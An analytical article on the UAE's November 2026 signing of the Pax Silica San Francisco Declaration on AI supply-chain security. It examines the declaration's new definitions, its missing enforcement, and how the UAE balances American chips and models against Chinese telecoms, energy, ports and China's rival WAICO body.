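On November 15, 2026, the UAE signed a second Pax Silica text in San Francisco, four days before BIS moved to restrict rented access to chips. The ten signatories agreed on definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, which the first Declaration left undefined. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as Qatar, Israel, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

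Helberg had said in January that members still needed to agree on both terms. He convened the signing at the Pax Silica Founders Retreat. He told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, and that the participants had agreed to treat their security as a shared responsibility. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) relayed his remarks in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

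### The two definitions

**Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and knowledge, along with the components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities behind them, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release. A technology qualifies only if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give them a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or threaten national or economic security.

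An Nvidia data-center chip easily meets this definition, and an engineer's knowledge of how to make one could too, even if no goods cross a border.

**Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services. They include ports and terminals, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories are concerned about disruption, damage, hostile control and unauthorized exposure of the data passing through these systems.

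The State Department describes these as the supply chains of "Super Intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people. The European Commission wanted the text to say that the EU understood the term to mean "artificial intelligence", the term used in the EU's AI law. Guancha reported that the final text has a footnote giving that meaning for some participants. It is unclear which meaning the UAE prefers, but the choice hardly matters in practice because both kinds of AI need the same chips, ports and power plants.

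### What changed since January

| Subject | Declaration the UAE signed in January | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | Mentioned but not defined | Defined by type and by the harm that could result |
| Whose control is a problem | "Undue" control, by nobody in particular | "Undue" control again, plus hostile actors |
| China | Not named | Not named |
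| Economic pressure | Excessive dependencies and non-market practices | The same, plus economic coercion |
| Organization | None | Five proposed working groups |
| Export controls | Each government's own | Still no common list or binding joint regime |

The new text refers to hostile actors and coercion, which brings it closer to the tougher version of the first Declaration that NE Global printed. The signatories still haven't named a hostile actor, so each government can decide for itself which actors are hostile.

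The new definition of critical infrastructure also fits the Gulf's wartime experience better than the first Declaration did. Disruption of energy networks and digital systems is a fair description of what drones did at Barakah and at Amazon's data centers. The signatories affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", but they did not promise to defend each other's infrastructure.

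### The five proposed working groups

The State Department said the text gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The path consists of five proposed working groups:

- **Policy that favors innovation.** This continues the push for light regulation in the June statement on AI opportunity, which the UAE also signed. It should cost Abu Dhabi little.
- **Adoption of AI in important industries.** The UAE has something to offer here, since its own government is adopting AI agents quickly.
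- **Supply chain cooperation** at every layer of the technology stack. For the UAE, this would overlap with the minerals framework of February.
- **"Safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs.** This is the least clear of the five. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as covering secure industrial hubs, which sounds like the planned park in Israel or the economic security zone in Kazakhstan. If it also covers shipping, the UAE's ports would be obvious candidates.
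- **Security and resilience.** This group seems the most likely to turn the two definitions into policy, so it could ask the most of the UAE.

In January, Helberg had planned to form groups around each member's expertise. The November groups are organized by subject instead, and it is unclear who will lead them or when they will meet.

### No common control list and little visible money

The definitions fill the gap Helberg identified, but the signatories did not agree on how to enforce them. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies, so each government still relies on its own laws. The text mainly sets out principles and a way of working, according to Guancha. It contains no shared list of controlled technologies and creates no legally binding regime for restricting exports to China.

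News accounts of the declaration do not mention deadlines, inspections or penalties. Bureaucracy Times found that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments and how Congress and the public can judge the results. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica in material accompanying its 2027 spending bill, but the request is not law.

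The funding is no clearer than it was in the summer. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the planned $250 million fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. Applications for the Silicon Highway, the cargo-checking project that starts in Panama, closed on August 20. The public listing showed awards of up to $50 million each but total program funding of $0. The $0 figure may be a clerical error, but the outlet had not identified a winner by November 17.

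The agreement on definitions is still useful. Before November, an Emirati official could reasonably have asked whether a commercial port had anything to do with AI security. The UAE has now signed a list that includes ports. American officials can start from that list, although they would still have to show that a particular buyer was hostile or that a sale would cause significant harm.

### Why only ten governments signed

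The ten signatories in San Francisco were the first ten governments to sign the original Declaration. Sweden, the eleventh, was not among them. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) calls the ten founding members, although Qatar, the UAE and India joined after the December summit.

The State Department probably invited members in order of seniority, though it is not known to have explained the list. Of the 25 members ITIF counts, 15 did not sign, including the Netherlands (home of ASML), Germany, Italy, Norway, Finland and the Philippines. Taiwan did not sign this text either.

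According to Guancha, the EU did not sign at the ceremony because the Commission could not get permission in time. Its member states had authorized it to negotiate only on November 11, four days earlier. The United States expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week, but by early December there was no report that they had. Ten days after the ceremony, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine other signatories.

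European governments also objected to the text. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that they considered the definitions vague and saw a risk to their freedom to regulate. Some wanted more objective criteria, because loose definitions could let Washington press allies into new technology restrictions in the name of supply chain security. France had already dismissed Pax Silica in June as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

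The European criticism of the wording has merit. Governments must judge what counts as "significant", "undue" or "hostile", and one that depends on American chips will find it hard to ignore the American view. But the vague terms also leave the UAE room to decide for itself that a Chinese investor is harmless. A precise list of forbidden buyers or equipment would give it much less freedom.

Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. "Blockading" is an exaggeration, because the signatories did not agree to withhold anything from China.

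"Small circle" is more accurate, but it reflects who was ready to sign more than any privileged status. The November signature brings no known special access to chips, money or markets, and Washington wanted more governments to join within days. The ten could still become an inner circle if the working groups start without the others and write rules that latecomers have to accept. The UAE would then help write those rules without the Netherlands.

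Israeli and Qatari officials also took part in the same signing at the retreat, which they had not done for the first Declaration. This is slightly better evidence for Helberg's hope that Pax Silica can bring the two countries closer, but signing a text with ten signatory governments is much less than establishing diplomatic relations.

### What the UAE would have to change

The San Francisco Declaration does not appear to require the UAE to pass any particular law, but applying its definitions seriously would require work in at least four areas.

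**Investment screening** would have to cover more than the mineral assets in the February framework. The November definitions would justify security reviews when a foreign company wants to buy into a port, a power network, a telecoms operator or a supplier of sensitive technology. The definitions apply less clearly to money leaving the country. For example, an Emirati fund that buys shares in a Chinese AI company sends capital to China, but not necessarily technology.

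For **ports**, the definition makes the earlier example of a Chinese shipping company buying 20 percent of an Emirati container terminal easier to discuss, but doesn't settle it. The terminal is clearly critical infrastructure, but a minority owner may not control it, and a commercial shipping company may not be hostile. The definition also covers exposure of data, so the UAE would need to know whether the new owner could see cargo records. The government could approve the sale and deny that access.

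Telecoms equipment is probably the hardest area for Abu Dhabi. The concern about exposed data closely resembles the old American argument against Huawei's role in Etisalat's 5G network. G42's break with Huawei did not change that role. Replacing working equipment would be expensive and disruptive. A cheaper first step would be to stop awarding new contracts to suppliers the UAE considered hostile.

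The same reasoning applies to a Chinese cloud region in Dubai, which could count as critical infrastructure if ministries or port operators stored sensitive records there. If it served only online shops, the UAE could plausibly argue that it did not count.

Export controls would have to cover knowledge as well as goods. Emirati officials would need to be able to stop a trader from re-exporting servers and a research partner from passing on chipmaking methods. Adopting the lists of the four international export control groups, none of which the UAE belongs to, would be an obvious way to make the November definition concrete.

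It is unclear whether the UAE has announced changes in any of these areas since signing. Less than three weeks had passed by early December, a short time for new legislation. The UAE can act quickly when it feels threatened, as it did when it suspended trade with Iran, but it has no comparable dispute with China.

The United States also has stronger means of pressure than the Declaration. American officials could ask for progress on ports or telecoms before extending G42's chip approval in April 2027.

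### Nvidia's leadership crisis and the smuggling testimony

The signing took place during a crisis at Nvidia, which makes the chips G42 most wants. Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) described the scandal as adding new uncertainty to the Middle East's technology plans, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

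Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. The board cited US government input and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang testified that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but lawmakers signaled they would keep investigating.

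No known public evidence connects Emirati buyers with the smuggling Huang described. The large case Kessler described to Congress in July involved servers diverted through Southeast Asia. Singapore is the only country in that region that signed the San Francisco Declaration, so even strict enforcement by all ten signatories would leave much of the route uncovered.

The testimony could still affect Gulf buyers because it makes it harder for anyone in Washington to treat chip smuggling as a minor problem. If Congress concludes that sellers' own checks are failing elsewhere, G42 may have to accept continuous monitoring of its chips to keep its place on the list.

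## The UAE between American and Chinese AI after signing

Almheiri wrote in July 2026, after the second Pax Silica summit, that the UAE has gone "all in" on American AI. That is accurate for chips, but Chinese companies still do a lot of business in the UAE in the rest of the supply chain. They sell the country mobile-network equipment, solar panels and batteries, and one runs a container terminal near Abu Dhabi. Another developed the open model that an Abu Dhabi university used to build a well-known reasoning system.

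Most of these arrangements predate the UAE's signature. Abu Dhabi kept them after joining Pax Silica, but that is weaker evidence of its intentions than new contracts would be. It is unclear how many technology contracts Chinese and Emirati companies have signed since January 2026.

### Chips and cloud services

Microsoft and G42 have permission to use Nvidia's advanced AI chips in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older AI processors to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. The UAE showed no interest. It was reportedly negotiating for 500,000 American chips a year, so a few thousand from Huawei would have been of little use.

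A UN scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The figures are based on where the machines are, not who made the chips, but they suggest China has little to spare for customers abroad.

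Cloud services are more mixed. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run data centers in the UAE, but so does Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. It opened a site in Dubai in 2016 and a second in October 2025, three months before the UAE joined Pax Silica. Neither of the declarations the UAE signed in 2026 requires it to close these sites, though American export law limits which chips Alibaba can run there.

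### Telecoms equipment and ports

Huawei has helped build Etisalat's 5G network since 2019. No American company makes the full set of radio equipment for a mobile network, so replacements would probably come from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea. All three countries have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The UAE could therefore replace Huawei with a supplier from a coalition country, but it would have to pay again for equipment it already has.

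COSCO Shipping Ports, part of a Chinese state-owned group, runs a container terminal at Khalifa Port, between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, under a 35-year concession signed in 2016. In November 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that American intelligence agencies had found what they believed was a secret Chinese military facility under construction at the port. Work stopped after the Biden administration complained, and the UAE said it had never agreed to host a Chinese base. In 2023, The Washington Post reported, citing leaked American documents, that work had resumed.

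That history may be one reason Helberg talks about ports so often. According to Asia Times, he told Politico around the time of the December summit that members could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", China's program of building and financing infrastructure abroad, by denying China the ability to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors. He was talking about future purchases, but the terminal at Khalifa Port is a harder problem because COSCO already has a contract that could run until 2051.

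The UAE also has ports to offer. Nofer Ramoul (2026) argues in *باكس سيليكا*, a column for the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, that the San Francisco Declaration raises the value of the ports that Emirati companies run around the world, because minerals, components and servers need reliable harbors. Those companies earn much of their money from Chinese cargo, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

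### Emirati models on Chinese foundations

The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center in Abu Dhabi, has released its own Falcon models since 2023. G42 worked with the American chipmaker Cerebras on Jais, a model for Arabic.

K2 Think has a more complicated origin. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released it in September 2025 for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They started from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which means that Alibaba had published the finished parameters for anyone to download. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and this version had 32 billion of them.) The Abu Dhabi team then did four things:

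1. It trained the downloaded model further on long worked solutions.
2. It rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as the result of a calculation.
3. It had the system draw up a plan before answering, make several attempts and pick the best one.
4. It ran the finished system on Cerebras chips.

MBZUAI built the model by further training Qwen, a Chinese base model, and used American hardware. It built the next version, released in January 2026, on a base model it had trained itself. The university can therefore do without a Chinese base, though starting from one costs much less.

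Open-weight models became more attractive in June, when the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models for almost three weeks. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that an Emirati company has downloaded and runs on its own machines. But newer Chinese models may become harder to get. Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times in August.

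Chinese AI also drives taxis in the UAE. The Chinese company WeRide and its American partner Uber began a commercial robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi in December 2024, and Baidu agreed in March 2025 to bring its driverless cars to Dubai. These cars film the streets, so they could raise the same worries about exposed data as Huawei's equipment.

### Energy equipment, minerals and research

Emirati data centers will probably depend on some Chinese equipment even if all their chips are American. In January 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, chose three Chinese suppliers for a solar plant that should deliver one gigawatt around the clock. JinkoSolar and JA Solar would supply the panels and CATL the batteries. The plant would have 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of storage, enough to supply one gigawatt for 19 hours without sun. Stargate UAE needs the same amount of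 power, although Masdar's plant is meant to supply the grid rather than a single customer.

The UAE would struggle to buy so much elsewhere, since China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity to make solar panels, according to the International Energy Agency. The UAE's other power sources depend less on Chinese suppliers. South Korea's KEPCO built the Barakah nuclear plant, and many Emirati gas plants use American turbines from GE Vernova.

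China's position is even stronger in some minerals. In 2024 it refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets and made 94 percent of sintered permanent magnets, the strong type used in motors, according to agency figures that Ramoul cites. The UAE has put money into alternatives. In October 2025, two months before Pax Silica began, the Abu Dhabi state investor ADQ pledged $600 million to the Orion critical minerals consortium, which includes the US International Development Finance Corporation. The pledge was a third of the consortium's initial $1.8 billion. New mines and refineries take years to build.

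In research, the UAE has moved toward the United States, partly because American law left it few alternatives. MBZUAI opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in May 2025. In 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that US export rules prevented an Emirati lunar rover, Rashid 2, from flying on China's Chang'e-7 mission because it contained American parts. Firefly Aerospace, a Texas company, later agreed to carry the rover.

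| Layer | American and allied suppliers or partners | Chinese suppliers or partners | Who has the stronger position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia; G42 approved for up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Huawei offered a few thousand chips in the region in 2025; no Emirati interest | United States, by far |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Alibaba, in Dubai since 2016, second site in October 2025 | United States |
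| Telecoms equipment | Ericsson, Nokia | Huawei, in Etisalat's 5G network since 2019 | Mixed |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic; also the UAE's own Falcon | Alibaba's Qwen, the base of K2 Think in September 2025 | United States, with Chinese models as an alternative |
| Robotaxis | Uber, as operator | WeRide (December 2024), Baidu (March 2025) | China |
| Energy equipment | GE Vernova turbines, KEPCO reactors | JinkoSolar, JA Solar and CATL, 5.2 gigawatts and 19 gigawatt-hours (January 2025) | China in solar and batteries |
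| Minerals | Orion, $600 million from ADQ (October 2025); framework of February 2026 | China refines 91 percent of magnet rare earths | China |
| Ports | India–Middle East–Europe Corridor, still planned | COSCO terminal at Khalifa Port, 35 years from 2016 | Mostly Emirati control, with a Chinese foothold |
| Research | MBZUAI laboratory in Silicon Valley (May 2025); Firefly | Place for Rashid 2 on Chang'e-7, lost by 2023 | United States |

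### What China has said

Chinese officials have mostly criticized Pax Silica as a way of dividing countries into camps. After Reuters reported in August that Washington was preparing to make its partners choose, the Chinese embassy in Washington said it opposed politicizing trade and technology. "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests," a spokesperson said. China also said it firmly opposes forcing countries to pick sides or creating rival blocs in AI, according to Sun Media's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026).

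None of these statements singles out the UAE. China was courting the country when Pax Silica began. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, started a Middle East tour there on December 12, 2025, while Helberg was hosting the first summit in Washington. China also has a lot of trade with the UAE to protect, about $102 billion in 2024 according to Chinese customs figures. The UAE's trade with the United States was only $39 billion in 2025, a record, according to Almheiri.

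Beijing has been harsher about similar arrangements. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in April 2025 Beijing warned it would punish countries that joined US-led trade deals meant to isolate China. That warning concerned tariffs and came eight months before Pax Silica. It gives Abu Dhabi a reason to be careful, but it was not a threat against the UAE.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

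China's more important response was to found a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

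The next day, President Xi Jinping called WAICO a major step by China to "answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. China can make an attractive offer to poorer countries because its developers publish many capable models that anyone can download. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) also emphasizes this strength.

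WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica, with a founding agreement that members must ratify and a headquarters in Shanghai. Pax Silica has a non-binding declaration and an office in the State Department. But WAICO was still preparing to operate in November, when China became the first of its 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South, and he invited more countries to join, according to Mchunu (2026) in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*.

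The UAE is not known to have joined WAICO. Eight more governments signed the agreement establishing it at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Fudan University (2026) lists the same eight under July 31, though Dominica signed on a different date. In mid-September, Sun Media still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica.

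Those two rounds of signatures total 37, one short of the November figure. The missing founder could be Singapore, which some lists already count as a member of both groups. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on September 9 only that the country had received an invitation and would consider it, and it is unclear whether it has accepted since. The UAE is unlikely to be the missing founder, because an Emirati signature would have caused a considerable stir in Washington.

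It is also unclear whether the UAE sent anyone to the Shanghai conference where WAICO began. Officials from 102 countries and international organizations took part, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Attending would have been an easy way to stay on good terms with China without joining anything.

The UAE's neighbor Oman, which is not in Pax Silica, was a founding member of WAICO, as Ameerudheen (2026) reported in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*. Iran's membership makes WAICO more awkward for Abu Dhabi, which suspended trade with Iran weeks after Iran signed. But it wouldn't necessarily stop the UAE from joining, since both countries already belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies.

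Some academics in the UAE welcomed WAICO. Ashraf Khalil Al Mulla of Zayed University told Xinhua that it could help countries agree on principles for responsible AI and narrow the technology gap between them. Khaled Shuaib of UAE University expected universities to benefit from joint research. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, was presumably looking for favorable comments, and neither man spoke for the UAE government. Still, both evidently felt free to praise a Chinese alternative six months after the UAE joined Pax Silica.

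### The American letter about choosing sides

In January, Helberg rejected a "purity test" for partners with ties to China. By August, his department had drafted something close to one. The United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from Pax Silica if they also joined China's organization, according to Martina (2026) in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

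Officials addressed the draft to the 35 governments that signed the June statement on AI opportunity, including the UAE. They wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that members could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", the Taipei Times reported. They did not name China. Kazakhstan's membership of both groups had alarmed the US government, and an American official said "you can't have it both ways".

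The letter would have little basis in the Declaration, which is non-binding and contains no rule against joining anything else. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, pointed out that the draft was not a binding decision and that the department had not yet sent it. It is unclear whether the department has sent it since.

The UAE could comply without changing anything, because the draft concerns membership in rival organizations. The draft would not stop Masdar from buying Chinese batteries or Etisalat from using Huawei. But if the State Department is willing to object to membership in WAICO, it might later object to a supplier. Asia Times argued in December that Pax Silica was an attempt to codify an American demand that partners not deepen their technology ties with China.

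The UAE would not automatically lose its chip supply if it were expelled from Pax Silica, because G42 and Microsoft get their chips under Commerce Department rules. But Abu Dhabi could hardly rely on Commerce to renew G42's approval while another department was expelling the UAE from its flagship coalition.

### The summit of November 19

Trump was due to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin on Thursday, November 19, four days after the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Al-Monitor. It is unclear whether the three leaders agreed on anything that affects AI supply chains. Also on November 19, the US Commerce Department published its rule against renting restricted chips through third countries, so the meeting did not stop Washington from tightening controls.

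A real thaw between Washington and Beijing would give American officials less reason to complain about the UAE's ties to Huawei or COSCO. But if Chinese companies could buy the best American chips directly, Washington would have less reason to reward Abu Dhabi for keeping its distance from them.

### Has the UAE chosen a side?

Almheiri makes the best case that the UAE has sided fully with the United States. She points to Emirati investments in Anthropic and xAI, the campus in Abu Dhabi, and G42's plan to let American partners monitor its chips continuously. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times in 2023 that "we cannot work with both sides."

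If this were true of the whole country, the UAE would be giving up Chinese suppliers even where no American license depended on it, for example by replacing Huawei's 5G equipment or reviewing COSCO's concession. The table contains no such case. G42 gave up its Chinese partners to get American chips, and Rashid 2 lost its Chinese flight because of American law. Both are evidence of American leverage rather than of a change in the UAE's preferences.

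Another interpretation is that the UAE has chosen America for chips and the most advanced models, and buys the rest from whoever suits it. Anwar Gargash, the president's diplomatic adviser, gave the best argument for this in a 2022 speech, well before Pax Silica. He said the UAE had no interest in choosing between great powers. Its main security relationship was with the United States, but more and more of its trade was with the East. At the signing in January, Al Hajeri similarly promised an "open, balanced and pragmatic" policy.

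This interpretation fits the table best. The UAE buys American products and accepts the conditions where the United States controls the supply, as with chips, and buys Chinese ones where China is cheaper or dominates production, as with solar panels and batteries. New Chinese contracts in energy or ports after January 2026 would strengthen this interpretation, while a decision to exclude Chinese suppliers from those sectors would be strong evidence against it.

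The third possibility is hedging, which means keeping a usable Chinese option in case American access ends. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* says Southeast Asian governments treat membership as a bet on being visibly aligned with Washington while they continue to balance the two powers. According to Sun Media, Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, thinks joining WAICO could give Singapore AI technology it cannot develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners. The same reasoning could apply to Abu Dhabi.

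Hedging, as distinct from ordinary trade, might mean installing a cluster of Huawei AI chips, keeping Chinese models ready for government use, joining WAICO, or delaying G42's move toward American ownership. The UAE is not known to have done any of this, though a deliberate delay over G42 would be hard to detect because selling a majority stake takes time anyway.

The UAE can't hedge much on chips because nobody in China is offering enough of them. Hedging on models takes little effort or expense, since a technician can download an open-weight Chinese model in an afternoon and store it, and K2 Think shows that Emirati researchers know how to use one. The table therefore supports the view that the UAE divides its business by layer, with models as a partial exception. Its motives are harder to judge, because a country that buys from both powers to save money also gains some insurance against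 either of them.

### What each course could cost Abu Dhabi

The UAE's access to American chips and models depends on permissions that Washington can withdraw, as the June order on Anthropic's models showed. If G42 lost its approval to buy chips, the campus could not grow as planned.

Moving still closer to the United States would mean replacing Huawei and perhaps buying out COSCO, which would be expensive and might provoke China. China has used its control of mineral supplies to retaliate in its tariff war with the United States. The UAE makes few products that need rare earths, so a minerals ban would do less direct harm to it than to Japan or South Korea. Delays in shipments of solar panels, batteries and spare parts would hurt more, because the country needs more electricity for its data centers. Panels already in the desert would keep producing power, though. China would also lose a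 large customer and trading hub, so severe retaliation is unlikely unless the UAE acts directly against Chinese companies.

Active hedging is the riskiest course as long as the UAE wants American chips. WAICO has little to offer a rich country with its own AI university and models, and joining could give Washington a reason to let G42's approval expire. A cluster of Huawei processors would probably alarm American officials even more and would replace only a small part of the computing power the UAE could lose.

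The present arrangement lets the UAE avoid most of these costs, but only as long as both powers tolerate it. American tolerance seemed to shrink between Helberg's remarks in January and the draft letter in August. Ramoul argues that the UAE's investments and operating experience give it a chance to influence this from inside the coalition by helping to write the rules on how equipment, knowledge and capital may move. For instance, an Emirati official on one of the new working groups could argue for a definition of hostile control that excludes ordinary commercial terminals.

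That influence would be worth less if G42 became an American company. The UAE can switch battery suppliers or download another model, but it could not easily buy back a majority stake in its most important AI company.
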